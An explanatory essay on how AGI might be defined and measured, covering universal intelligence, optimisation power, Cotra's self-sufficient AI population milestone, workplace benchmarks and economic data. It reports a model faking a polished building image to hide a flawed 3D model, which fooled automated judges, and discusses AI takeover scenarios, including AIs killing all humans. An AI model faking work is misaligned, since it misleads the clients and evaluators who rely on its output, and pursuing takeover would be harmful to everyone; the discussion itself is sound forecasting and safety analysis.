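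No program can compute the complexity K of every string. Suppose one existed and was a million bits long. A slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above two million bits. But this second program would describe that string in only a little over a million bits, so the string's complexity could not be above two million. This contradiction shows that the original program cannot exist.

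Searching for the shortest description by trial and error doesn't work either. Some programs run forever, and no general method can distinguish all of them from slow programs that eventually stop. Finding a short description shows that K is no larger than its length, but a shorter one may exist.

Legg and Hutter accept that this makes universal intelligence a definition rather than a test. They compare it with randomness. A sequence is random if it contains no pattern, but nobody can check for every possible pattern, so statisticians check for many common ones. If statisticians defined randomness as passing those checks, a patterned sequence built to pass them would count as random. Legg and Hutter would rather keep the definition strict and improve the tests. Their approach is reasonable for explaining a concept, but a forecaster who has to announce whether AGI has arrived will still need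 a test.

### A worked example

If there were only two environments, with complexities of 1 and 3, their weights would be 1/2 and 1/8.

| | Simple environment (weight 0.5) | Complex environment (weight 0.125) | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.45 + 0.025 = 0.475 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.30 + 0.1125 = 0.4125 |

Agent A scores higher overall, although it fails badly in the complex environment. B's lead there is 0.7, compared with A's lead of 0.3 in the simple environment, but the complex environment has only a quarter of the weight.

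Complex environments could make up for their small weights by being numerous. If there were two environments of complexity 3 and each agent scored the same in both, B would score higher overall, 0.525 to 0.5. This effect is limited because the weights add up to at most 1. The environments beyond some complexity therefore have a tiny combined weight, however many there are, and Legg and Hutter note that the shortest programs contribute by far the most to the sum.

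This weighting is a problem for anyone who cares about complex settings such as shops and committees. A program that simulated even a small shop, with its suppliers and customers, would probably be many thousands of bits long, and every ten extra bits cut an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Success in that shop would add almost nothing to the score directly. Legg and Hutter's best answer is that the score summarises a general ability. An agent can do well across all the simple environments only by spotting patterns and planning ahead, and those skills are useful in complex environments too.

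Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has very low universal intelligence because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit some pattern in almost any environment. It still does badly on a playground slide where resting at the bottom earns a little reward, climbing earns none, and sliding down earns much more. An agent that looks two turns ahead will climb. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every possible environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, would have the highest possible score, but no computer could run it.

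Complexity is also different from difficulty. A very complicated environment might give the full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity to reward sensible guesses about how the world works, even if some of those guesses turn out badly. They describe a game in which a stranger hands over a $10 note each time the player answers "yes", until the thirteenth "yes", when the stranger shoots the player. A player not smart enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive, but "yes" was the more intelligent choice. A single bankrupt shop is therefore weak evidence against a shopkeeper's intelligence.

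*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the one-sentence definition as similar to many others that link intelligence to good decision-making, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that leads to the formula. An agent that knows nothing about its surroundings may do well to start with simple guesses, but it doesn't follow that success in simple surroundings should carry more weight in a measure of intelligence. The people judging an agent may also know a lot about its surroundings, as people choosing a shopkeeper know about shops.

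The weights also depend partly on the programming language used to write the descriptions. Switching languages changes complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can translate the other. But a difference of a few bits can change the result of a close comparison. If a second language reversed the two complexities in the example, B would win by 0.525 to 0.2125. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but concede that nobody has found an elegant way to remove this dependence on language.

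### What "human level" would mean

A definition of AGI needs a human score for comparison, but nobody knows what that score is. Legg and Hutter suggest that it may not be very high, even compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human eyes, ears and other senses. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* argues that people would probably score very low, because most would be very bad at predicting what a complicated, randomly chosen computer program will do.

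So a machine could exceed the human score by being good at abstract patterns that people have no reason to care about. Suppose a typical human scores 0.7 in the example's simple environment and 0.8 in its complex one. Whether each of the two agents counts as AGI then depends on how the forecaster compares it with the human.

| Rule | Human | Agent A | Agent B | Which agent reaches human level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
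| Weight by simplicity | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.4125 | A |
| Weight equally | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 | B |
| Match the human in each environment | 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.9 | Neither |

Agent A reaches human level under the first rule while getting a quarter of the human's reward in the complex environment. Hardly anyone who asks when AGI will arrive means an agent like that. The goal-centred definition that forecasters use therefore keeps Legg and Hutter's idea of success across many environments but replaces their weights. It counts real situations where people pursue goals, such as running a business, finding somewhere to live or winning an argument. This makes the definition more useful but less universal, because someone has to choose the situations.

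A mind can also be general without reaching human level. The article *general intelligence* describes a possible mind that is weaker than a human's but still highly general, perhaps because it lacks the special abilities that humans evolved for running, throwing stones and outwitting each other. It concludes that "AGI" and "human-level AI" should not be treated as the same idea. A system that could learn any trade, but only slowly, and that any market trader could fool would be general, but it would not meet the goal-centred definition, which requires it to match the human ability to achieve goals.

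The opposite mistake is to infer too much from a single failure or success. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that abilities which go together in people need not go together in AI. Mitchell's warning about exam scores therefore applies to failures too, and an odd error does not by itself disprove outstanding general intelligence. This is a reason to test a system in many kinds of situations, but it also makes an average score harder to interpret, because two systems with the same average may have very different abilities.

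### Optimisation power

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) call Legg and Hutter's sentence the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had used the same phrase four years earlier for a measure of a different kind. Instead of averaging rewards over environments, *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts from a single outcome and asks how few of the possible outcomes would have been as good, by the agent's own preferences:

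**optimisation power = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)**

Suppose the shop's first year could have ended in 1,024 equally likely ways if its owner had acted at random. If the actual result is the best of them, the owner has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power, because only one outcome in 1,024 is as good and 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. If 256 of the outcomes, or one in four, are at least as good as the actual result, the figure is 2 bits. The worst possible result gives 0 bits. With each extra bit, half as many outcomes are at least as good as the actual one.

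The measure takes each agent's goals as given and requires only a ranking of outcomes, so it can compare agents that want entirely different things. One shopkeeper may want to make money and another to meet the neighbours, and each can be scored by how high the outcome they achieve ranks among the possible outcomes, according to their own preferences.

An observer has to work out what those goals are. Yudkowsky argues that observers should attribute preferences only when doing so makes the world easier to predict. Otherwise, one could always explain a jumbled sequence of 30 coin flips by saying that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence and got it. Saying that a coin "wants" to land heads adds nothing to saying that it always lands heads. But knowing a driver's destination lets an observer predict where the car will end up, even if roadworks make each turn hard to predict.

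*How to measure optimisation power* objects that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. If the 1,024 possible results of the shop's first year are spaced one dollar apart, the best scores 10 bits. It would also score 10 bits if it made the owner a millionaire and the other 1,023 led to bankruptcy. The difference between these two cases matters a great deal for forecasting what AI will do to the world.

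A commenter on a follow-up post raised another difficulty by comparing two tasks, each requiring an output of 10 million ones and zeros. In the first, neighbouring digits must match, so only two outputs qualify, all ones or all zeros, and success counts as 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds nice. Far more outputs qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, yet writing a good song seems much harder than repeating one digit. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because a person sees the shortcut at once, and that it would be harder for a blind search. His reply supports using bits to measure how small a target is, but it also implies that the number of bits differs from what people mean when they call an achievement intelligent.

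In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky distinguished intelligence from optimisation power by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, which was a powerful optimiser only at chess. "Efficient" accounts for the slowness of evolution, which produced eyes and wings but needed billions of years of trial and error. Yudkowsky thought human engineers would do overwhelmingly better with the same time and as many experiments, so he suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used.

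Legg and Hutter had already rejected this step. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They agree that efficient algorithms are valuable, but they keep efficiency out of the definition. Their example seems to fit the ordinary meaning of "intelligent". Yudkowsky has the better case when one system has vastly more resources than another, since enough resources can make a very poor method succeed.

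### The exchange with Robin Hanson

The economist Robin Hanson, who shared a blog with Yudkowsky in October 2008, replied to Yudkowsky's proposal to divide by resources. Hanson thought the division made little sense and that economists already had a better tool, the production function. Yudkowsky answered the next day in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which begins with what a good definition should do.

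- It should separate what a thing does from what it looks like. A machine that nobody can distinguish from a bird must be able to fly, but knowing this does not help anyone build an aeroplane. Yudkowsky thinks the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, has the same fault.
- It should give a quantity, as aerodynamic lift does, so that engineers can tell how close they are.
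- It should not use humans as the yardstick. The Wright brothers would have learned little from a "Fly-Q" test based on the average pigeon.
- It should allow comparisons between minds with different preferences.
- It should let an observer recognise intelligence from behaviour, without assuming in advance what the system wants.
- It should give a very high rating to something that can build a shell of solar collectors around a star, and a low one to something that couldn't build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to.

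Yudkowsky also wanted the definition to include creative shortcuts. The rules of chess forbid removing the opponent's queen without capturing it, but outside a game, a similar move may be the cleverest one available. A definition that counts only legal moves limits intelligence to solving problems as someone else has defined them.

This requirement conflicts with Yudkowsky's wish for a practical test, because a fixed test has to specify in advance what the system may do and what counts as success. Imagine a test that grades shopkeepers on ordering stock, serving customers and keeping the shelves tidy. One candidate notices that the shop is next to a new railway station, closes it, and lets the premises to a coffee chain for three times the old profit. That candidate fails every item but achieves the owner's goal better than anyone else. The examiners could add a mark for subletting, but the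 next candidate would think of something else they had not listed.

Yudkowsky's definition gives up a fixed list of tasks to test, so it can give credit for unexpected ways of achieving a goal. It relies on optimisation power, which nobody can calculate exactly for a real problem, though various methods can approximate it. Many versions of the labour-centred definition make the opposite choice. They are easier to apply because they list the tasks, as a vocational exam does, but they can miss somebody who makes the job unnecessary.

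Hanson's production function is a formula for how much a system produces from given inputs. Suppose two analysts who share a computer write 10 reports a week. With a second computer, they would write 11. If the firm instead replaced one analyst with a more able one, the pair would write 14. The extra computer adds one report and the extra ability adds four. Economists call such rates of change partial derivatives. Dividing the 10 reports by the total cost of the office would mix the two effects. Hanson proposed studying intelligence this way, as one input among several, but admitted that it would be hard to group so many kinds of task and input, or to decide which inputs count as intelligence.

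Yudkowsky conceded that dividing bits by computing steps is a crude way to rate a mind. If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion steps and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, they get the same rating. But the second has hit a target about a trillion times smaller with only twice the computing, so it is probably much better designed. Yudkowsky called the division "handwaving" to remind people to pay attention to resources. Yudkowsky also pointed out that a partial derivative is itself a division, of a small increase in output by a small increase in input, and asked whether using one was really so much less naive.

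The main dispute was over how to measure the output. Ten loaves are worth about ten times as much as one, but two copies of a computer file are worth little more than one, and nobody can directly add an essay to a drug design. Economists add up unlike things by their market prices. Yudkowsky replied that this leaves the valuing to hedge funds and other traders, who have to use intelligence to do it: "A society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations." Prices therefore depend on valuations that a theory of intelligence should explain. They also can't show how intelligent a whole economy is, because the economy sets them.

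Yudkowsky made this point six weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed, which helped his case. Markets had badly overpriced securities backed by American mortgages, so anyone who measured financial skill by market value in 2006 would have rated the people who created those securities very highly.

Yudkowsky considered looking inside the machine instead. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had argued that an ideal AI would spread its computing power so that moving a little from one task to another brought no gain. The value of each resource could then be measured by how much it added to the AI's own expected success. But an outsider who sees a mind trade two units of processing for one unit of memory can't tell whether memory is really twice as valuable or the mind uses it badly. The method therefore works only if the outsider already knows that the mind is well organised.

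Production functions also assume a fixed set of steps, and Yudkowsky thought that much of what intelligence does is skip steps. An AI might find a way to reach its goal that makes half the steps obsolete, or even do away with money. Wages are also little evidence about minds outside the human range, because the available figures show what employers pay for differences between people. Yudkowsky illustrated this by asking how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund.

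Each of them seems right in criticizing the other's measure. Dividing bits by resources gives a number with no clear meaning, and people cannot price an achievement until somebody understands it. Hanson's method works well where the tasks and their prices are already settled, so it suits forecasts about existing jobs. It is less useful for measuring the ability to find new tasks or drop old ones.

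Yudkowsky ended with a ranking, which gives less information than a numerical score. One system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This may be nearly enough for a definition of AGI, which only requires judging whether a system matches humans. But many pairs can't be ranked this way. If a system plans faster than people but misreads them more often, it ranks neither above nor below them until somebody decides how much each situation counts.

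### A self-sufficient AI population

A forecaster can avoid some of these choices by naming one very demanding goal. Ajeya Cotra did this in January 2026 in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI. The writer Dean Ball had recently described Claude Opus 4.5, then a new Anthropic model, as basically AGI. Cotra disagreed, pointing out that the model could not yet run a profitable vending machine. But Cotra did not find the argument over the word very interesting, and proposed forecasting "a completely self-sufficient AI population" instead.

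The population consists of AI systems together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that keep them running. It is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Cotra notes that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had suggested a similar working definition of AGI the year before.

To survive, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace every part of the equipment they run on. At first they could make room for more copies by writing more efficient software, but those savings would run out. They would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power sources for them. Over the centuries they would face shortages, pollution from their own industry, and solar storms that damage power grids. Cotra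 expects they would need to make scientific discoveries well beyond what humans know.

Much of this would be paid work if people did it, but with nobody left alive there would be no wages or customers, so there would be no way to weight the tasks by price. The milestone depends on whether the AIs keep going, so it automatically includes physical work and problems that no job description mentions. In these respects it is close to the goal-centred definition.

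Cotra's test of whether AI could survive without people leaves out other goals that people pursue. An AI population could run the world's chip factories and still be unable to win a vote in a committee of humans, because a world without people wouldn't require that skill. Survival also doesn't always require intelligence. Legg and Hutter remark that if it did, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Cotra's test is demanding because today's AI depends on one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. If AI someday ran on microscopic machines that copied themselves from common elements, as Cotra thinks it eventually might, surviving without people would be much weaker evidence of general ability.

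Cotra chose the milestone partly because of an interest in whether AI could take over the world. AIs that killed every human before becoming self-sufficient would soon stop working too, so self-sufficiency has to come before that kind of takeover. But AIs might control the world while still relying on people for physical tasks, so Cotra warns against waiting for the milestone before putting safeguards in place. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population of AIs might exist within five years of January 2026 and more likely than not will within ten.

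Whether the milestone has arrived depends on deployment as well as ability. Suppose two countries have the same AI models and neither can get outside help. AI-controlled robots already maintain the power stations in the first country, while people maintain them in the second. If everybody died, the first country's AIs might carry on, but the second's would probably lose power before they could build the robots they needed. A definition based on feasibility alone would treat the two countries alike, because their models are equally capable.

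Cotra calls this dependence "a feature rather than a bug". Once AI can handle every step of its own production, Cotra expects the companies involved to automate quickly because it will be faster and cheaper. Regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks might delay them, but Cotra doubts the delay would exceed a couple of years. Somebody who expects it to last decades will give a very different forecast, and Cotra wants that kind of disagreement to be visible. The milestone may still be hard to date. Cotra expects a period when AIs do most of the research and robots do much of the labour, but people still do a few tasks and nobody is sure whether the AIs could manage without them.

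## Testing the labour-centred definition: tasks, jobs and the economy

Nobody can try AI in every job, so evidence that it can do most economically important work has to come from samples. Researchers can look at separate tasks, whole jobs, or the effects of AI on the economy. Tasks are the easiest to test, but the labour-centred definition is about work as people are paid to do it, which usually means whole jobs. Economic statistics cover every job, but they depend on both what AI can do and whether employers have started using it.

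### Tests of tasks

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on the reports, spreadsheets and other products that professionals make. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP and chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay within them, 44 in all. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one task, described in Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, a police firearms trainer has to write a report for the chief about buying new rifles. The average task takes an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the AI's product with a human's without being told which was which.

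Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, with graders judging 47.6% of its products at least as good as the human's. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, which uses longer projects from fields such as consulting, finance and design. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than GPT-6 Astra.

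GPT-5.2's score of 70.9% is the share of comparisons in which graders rated its product at least as good as the expert's, not the share of the work that AI can do. Suppose graders compare two equally good experts, prefer each of them 40% of the time and call the other 20% ties. Each expert would then score 60%, so a score of about 60% would indicate equality. On that assumption, GPT-5.2's products were somewhat better than the typical expert's. But the products that lost could include both near misses and unusable work, and the difference would matter a lot to an employer. Graders also agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

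Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total, roughly a third of Chopra and colleagues' estimate of the American labour market's value. Even a perfect score would therefore directly cover only that share of American work by wages, though an AI that writes good reports for one industry can probably write them for others.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI on 240 whole freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating a video or drawing up floor plans. The projects took the original freelancers a median of 11.5 hours. An AI succeeds if human evaluators think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* calls the result the automation rate.

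The best automation rate was 2.5% in October 2025. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised it to 16.1% by July 2026. Evaluators had graded only 218 of the projects when the American government restricted access to the model. If it had failed all the remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%, still well above the next-best model's 8.3%. Part of the improvement came from the harness. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that one agent did the work while another inspected it as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on a project, compared with $50 for the other models.

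*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) covers a wider range of office work. More than 250 industry experts helped develop its more than 1,000 tasks in 55 fields, all with verifiable results. In June 2026, the AI systems tested fully completed an average of fewer than 1% of the hardest tasks. In September, GPT-6 Astra, the model that Brockman said met the bar for AGI, scored 59.3%, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher in November, or about 64.5%. Most of the difference from June is probably due to the scoring. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI's comparison gives partial credit and covers 122 tasks, rather than counting only full passes on the hardest ones.

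| Test | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts judge the product at least as good as a professional's | 70.9% (December 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | A reasonable client would accept the whole project | 16.1% (July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam, partial credit | Each part done correctly earns marks | About 64.5% (November 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam, hardest tasks | Everything is correct | Below 1% on average (June 2026) |

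These scoring rules can give very different results for the same work. Suppose a budget report has 20 requirements, of which an AI meets 18 and a human expert meets 17. The AI gets 90% with partial credit, beats the expert in a direct comparison, and fails if the report has to be perfect. If both repeated these results on 100 such reports, the AI would score 90%, 100% or 0%, depending on the rule. The expert would also get 0% under the strictest rule, so a low full-pass rate doesn't show that AI is worse than people unless people have taken the same test.

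The tests also sample different work. Many of the freelance projects require specialist design software, which AI agents operate badly. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model was flawed. Automated judges missed problems like this because they also operate the software badly, and they gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that human evaluators did.

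The tests also differ in how much information the AI gets at the start. GDPval's requests include everything the worker needs, but in GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, the AI has to find much of it. One assignment, described in Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, provides about 2,000 files on a private equity fund's purchase of a snack company. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks across 11 fields. Every model scored zero in law, and only one scored above zero in finance, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). Safety filters lowered some models' scores in biology and security, but they don't seem to explain the results in law and finance.

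METR takes another approach and measures the length of task that AI can handle. As *Work Agents* (2026) explains, METR records how long tasks take human experts and estimates the task length at which an AI succeeds 50% of the time, called its time horizon. METR reported on 20 November 2026 that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would reach a full working month, about 167 hours, in nine or ten months.

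An employer usually wants more than 50% reliability. If the AI were equally likely to go wrong in every hour of a task, a 27-hour horizon would mean 90% success on tasks of about four hours and 99% success on tasks of about 24 minutes. Real AI systems can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so these figures are only a guide.

METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the time a task takes people may be a poor measure of its difficulty for AI in other fields. On the Remote Labor Index, projects that took people longer were not reliably harder for AI, according to 新智元. A time horizon of 27 hours for programming therefore doesn't mean that AI can complete an animation project that takes a person 27 hours.

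### From tasks to jobs

Most jobs consist of tasks that depend on each other. Suppose an accountant needs ten steps to produce a set of accounts, and AI gets each step right 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. About four clients in ten would then get accounts with a mistake.

| Reliability of each step | All 10 steps right | All 50 steps right |
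|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Failures are often not independent. If the AI goes wrong only with clients who have foreign income, and they make up 5% of all clients, then 95% of the accounts will be entirely correct. An AI that finds and corrects four-fifths of its own errors would also do better, improving from 95% to 99% on each step and from 60% to 90% on the accounts. But an undetected error at step two can make all the later steps useless.

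OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how much agents' success can vary within one occupation. In October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training run, 35% at launching one, and 25% at writing the code that runs a finished model for users. These three rates average 46%, but a project that needed one task of each kind would succeed only about 7% of the time if the failures were independent.

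These rates are also much lower than you would expect from METR's time horizon. METR's tasks have checkable answers, while OpenAI's come from its own research, where the agents have to work with a large company's code and plans. This seems a good reason to trust the lower figures more when judging whether AI can replace a researcher.

An AI can do most tasks without being able to do any whole job. In a firm where ten people each have ten equally long tasks, an AI might be able to do nine of each person's tasks but not the tenth. The coverage formula then gives it 90% if the forecaster lists tasks and zero if the forecaster lists jobs.

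The firm might still need far fewer people. If the ten remaining tasks can be separated from the rest, it could give them all to one employee and let nine others go. If each remaining task depends on knowing everything else about a particular client, the firm may not be able to combine them this way. Somebody forecasting unemployment should therefore consider which jobs AI can do today and whether employers can divide up the jobs differently.

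Most tests also omit important parts of jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that require a lot of unwritten knowledge, conversations with other people, private personal data or a company's own software. They also found that AI did worse when they gave it less information about the task. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve working directly with the client or evaluating the results over a long period. Transformer noted in 2025 that models did worse in many occupations where people build relationships slowly or have to work out what a client really wants. A wedding planner, for example, spends much of the job finding out how the couple's wishes differ from their parents'.

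Workers also have to deal with the results of their earlier decisions. An analyst who recommends the wrong supplier in March will still be dealing with late deliveries in June. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that tests such as GDPval end as soon as the AI delivers its product, so they can't show whether it recovers from unexpected failures or learns from its history. Some newer tests cover part of this gap, such as *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which gives AI a series of connected professional assignments so that experience from one can help with the next.

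Physical work is the largest omission. Ethan Mollick considers Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by a definition restricted to intellectual work on a computer, but he accepts that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs (One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. Robots are cost-competitive with people for 0.3% of job tasks, and if past price trends continue, that share would take 40 years to reach 10%.

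Anthropic estimates that robots or language models can do some form of the tasks that make up about 80% of working time. A forecaster who ignored price and counted tasks that AI can do only in limited settings might therefore conclude that AI already covers most work. A price limit would exclude nearly all of the physical tasks.

The most direct test would be to give AI real jobs for long enough to see the consequences. Researchers could choose 100 jobs at random, with better-paid jobs more likely to be chosen, and let AI do each one for a year at less than the usual wage. Employers would compare the results with an ordinary worker's. With 100 jobs, chance could easily move the result by ten points, so success in 65 would be good evidence that AI can do most work, measured by wages, but success in 52 would not. The experiment would be expensive, and some employers would refuse to take part.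 But it would test how AI handles conversations, its earlier mistakes and physical work without a separate exam for each.

### Evidence from the economy

Programming is a useful field for studying AI's economic effects because many programmers already use AI. In 2026 Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise to match the extra activity.

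A simple calculation shows how this can happen. A release might take 100 hours, with 36 spent writing code and 64 spent deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, an increase of 180%, the coding takes about 13 hours. The other work still takes 64, so the total is 77 hours and the team can make about 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could make only about 56% more releases.

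*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, 2026) stresses that people's ability to verify what AI produces has to grow along with AI's ability to produce it. If reviewers can't keep up, extra code waits in a queue or goes out unchecked. This could explain the release figures, but it's also possible that some of the extra code was of little use, or that the teams had no more products that customers wanted.

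National figures are even harder to interpret. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. If AI were already doing most work at a fraction of the cost, productivity would surely be growing much faster. But slow adoption could also keep growth low.

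Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, International Business Times reported in December. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Replacing people with machines would tend to lower this share, but it can also fall for other reasons, such as high profits in a few large companies, so the figure alone is weak evidence of what AI can do.

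AI may affect hiring before it affects total employment. Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026) reports studies in which employment of young workers fell by 7.7% to 19% in the occupations most exposed to AI, while experienced workers kept their jobs and pay. These correlations don't establish that AI was the cause. In an Anthropic survey of 58 American client companies, only two had cut one of their own jobs because of AI, but two-thirds had slowed hiring.

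### Whether AGI is a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone, because nothing in particular has to happen when AI reaches it. In a keynote published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan divides AI's effect on the economy into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies build products from them, early users learn to use the products, and then whole industries reorganise. He expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has barely begun, even in software.

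Narayanan's main example is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners gained little when they only replaced that engine with an electric one. The large gains came after about 40 years, once they had learned to put power wherever they needed it and arrange the building around an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained, hired and dismissed workers. If AI follows the same pattern, most offices would change little for years after a laboratory produced a system that met the labour-centred definition.

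Narayanan and Kapoor also think a claim to have reached AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on. A system's effects would depend on later products, laws and organisational changes, so people could judge its importance only in retrospect.

Someone who favours the labour-centred definition can answer that it concerns feasibility. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), for example, describes AGI as making it "feasible" to do all economically valuable work with computing power. Electric motors, likewise, worked before factory owners knew where to put them. Knowing that a change is feasible can also be useful long before it happens. A student choosing a five-year degree, for instance, would want to know whether AI can already do the job it leads to.

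Relying on feasibility makes the definition harder to check, as Aguilera Briones noted. But trials can provide evidence before adoption is widespread, so forecasters needn't wait 40 years, though they may wait longer than they would for a test score.

It is also uncertain whether AI would take as long to adopt as electricity did. AI that can do most work could presumably help to redesign factories, retrain staff and write to regulators, which electric motors could not do. Adoption would still depend on people to grant permits and sign contracts, and on builders to put up new premises. Narayanan accepts that a discontinuity such as AI improving itself could make future effects unlike past ones, but is not especially worried about it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of the delay comes from work that AI could do itself.

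### Competence and coordination

In October 2026 Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg, all of Google DeepMind, proposed definitions based on how AI would affect the economy. The essay *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* presents the idea, and *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives the mathematics. They keep Legg and Hutter's description of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but apply it to organisations, since companies compete with other companies rather than with individual workers. The proposal therefore draws on both main definitions of AGI.

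Imas and colleagues distinguish competence from coordination. Competence is skill at productive tasks, such as coding or writing. Coordination is the ability to work with others, including dividing up tasks and passing them on without losing information. The office system from the first section is highly competent, since it writes the committee's best papers, but it coordinates poorly and loses every vote.

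Their main example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Each coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and each writer scores the reverse. A firm needs both skills, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average scores in the two skills, which stays low if either skill is weak. A coder working alone gets 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 for each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI that matches the average person working alone would have a competence of about 1.7, far below this team's.

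Coordination determines how large a firm should be. People in larger firms can specialise more, but they also spend more time in meetings and misunderstand each other more often. In the example, output per worker is highest at this size:

**best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1**

| Average coordination | Best number of workers or AI copies |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.78 | About 7 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
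| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Greater competence raises output at every firm size without changing the best size. But the best size grows without limit as coordination approaches 1. When coordination exceeds 1, each additional copy makes the others more productive, so one giant firm can undercut all the small ones if enough people want its product.

Imas and colleagues use these two abilities to define four levels of AI, but Imas explains that they chose the thresholds according to how AI would transform the economy. The example has one large market, which can absorb any amount of output, and one small market.

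| Level | Ability | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the human average in competence and coordination | All 14 people keep working, but for lower pay |
| Supercompetent AI | Better than every human at both tasks, with coordination no higher than 1 | AI firms stay small, and coordinators earn more than specialists |
| Supercooperative AI | Coordination above 1, but not better than the best humans at every task | One giant AI firm supplies the large market, and some coordinators lose their jobs |
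| Superintelligence | Better than every human at both tasks and in coordination, which is above 1 | A giant AI firm supplies the large market, specialists work in the small one, and coordinators lose their jobs |

Minimal AGI cuts the specialists' pay by 30%, from 4.15 to 2.90, and the coordinators' by 46%, from 2.41 to 1.30, in units where running one copy of the AI costs 1. Nobody loses a job, so a government that waited for unemployment to rise would miss the arrival of AGI in this economy.

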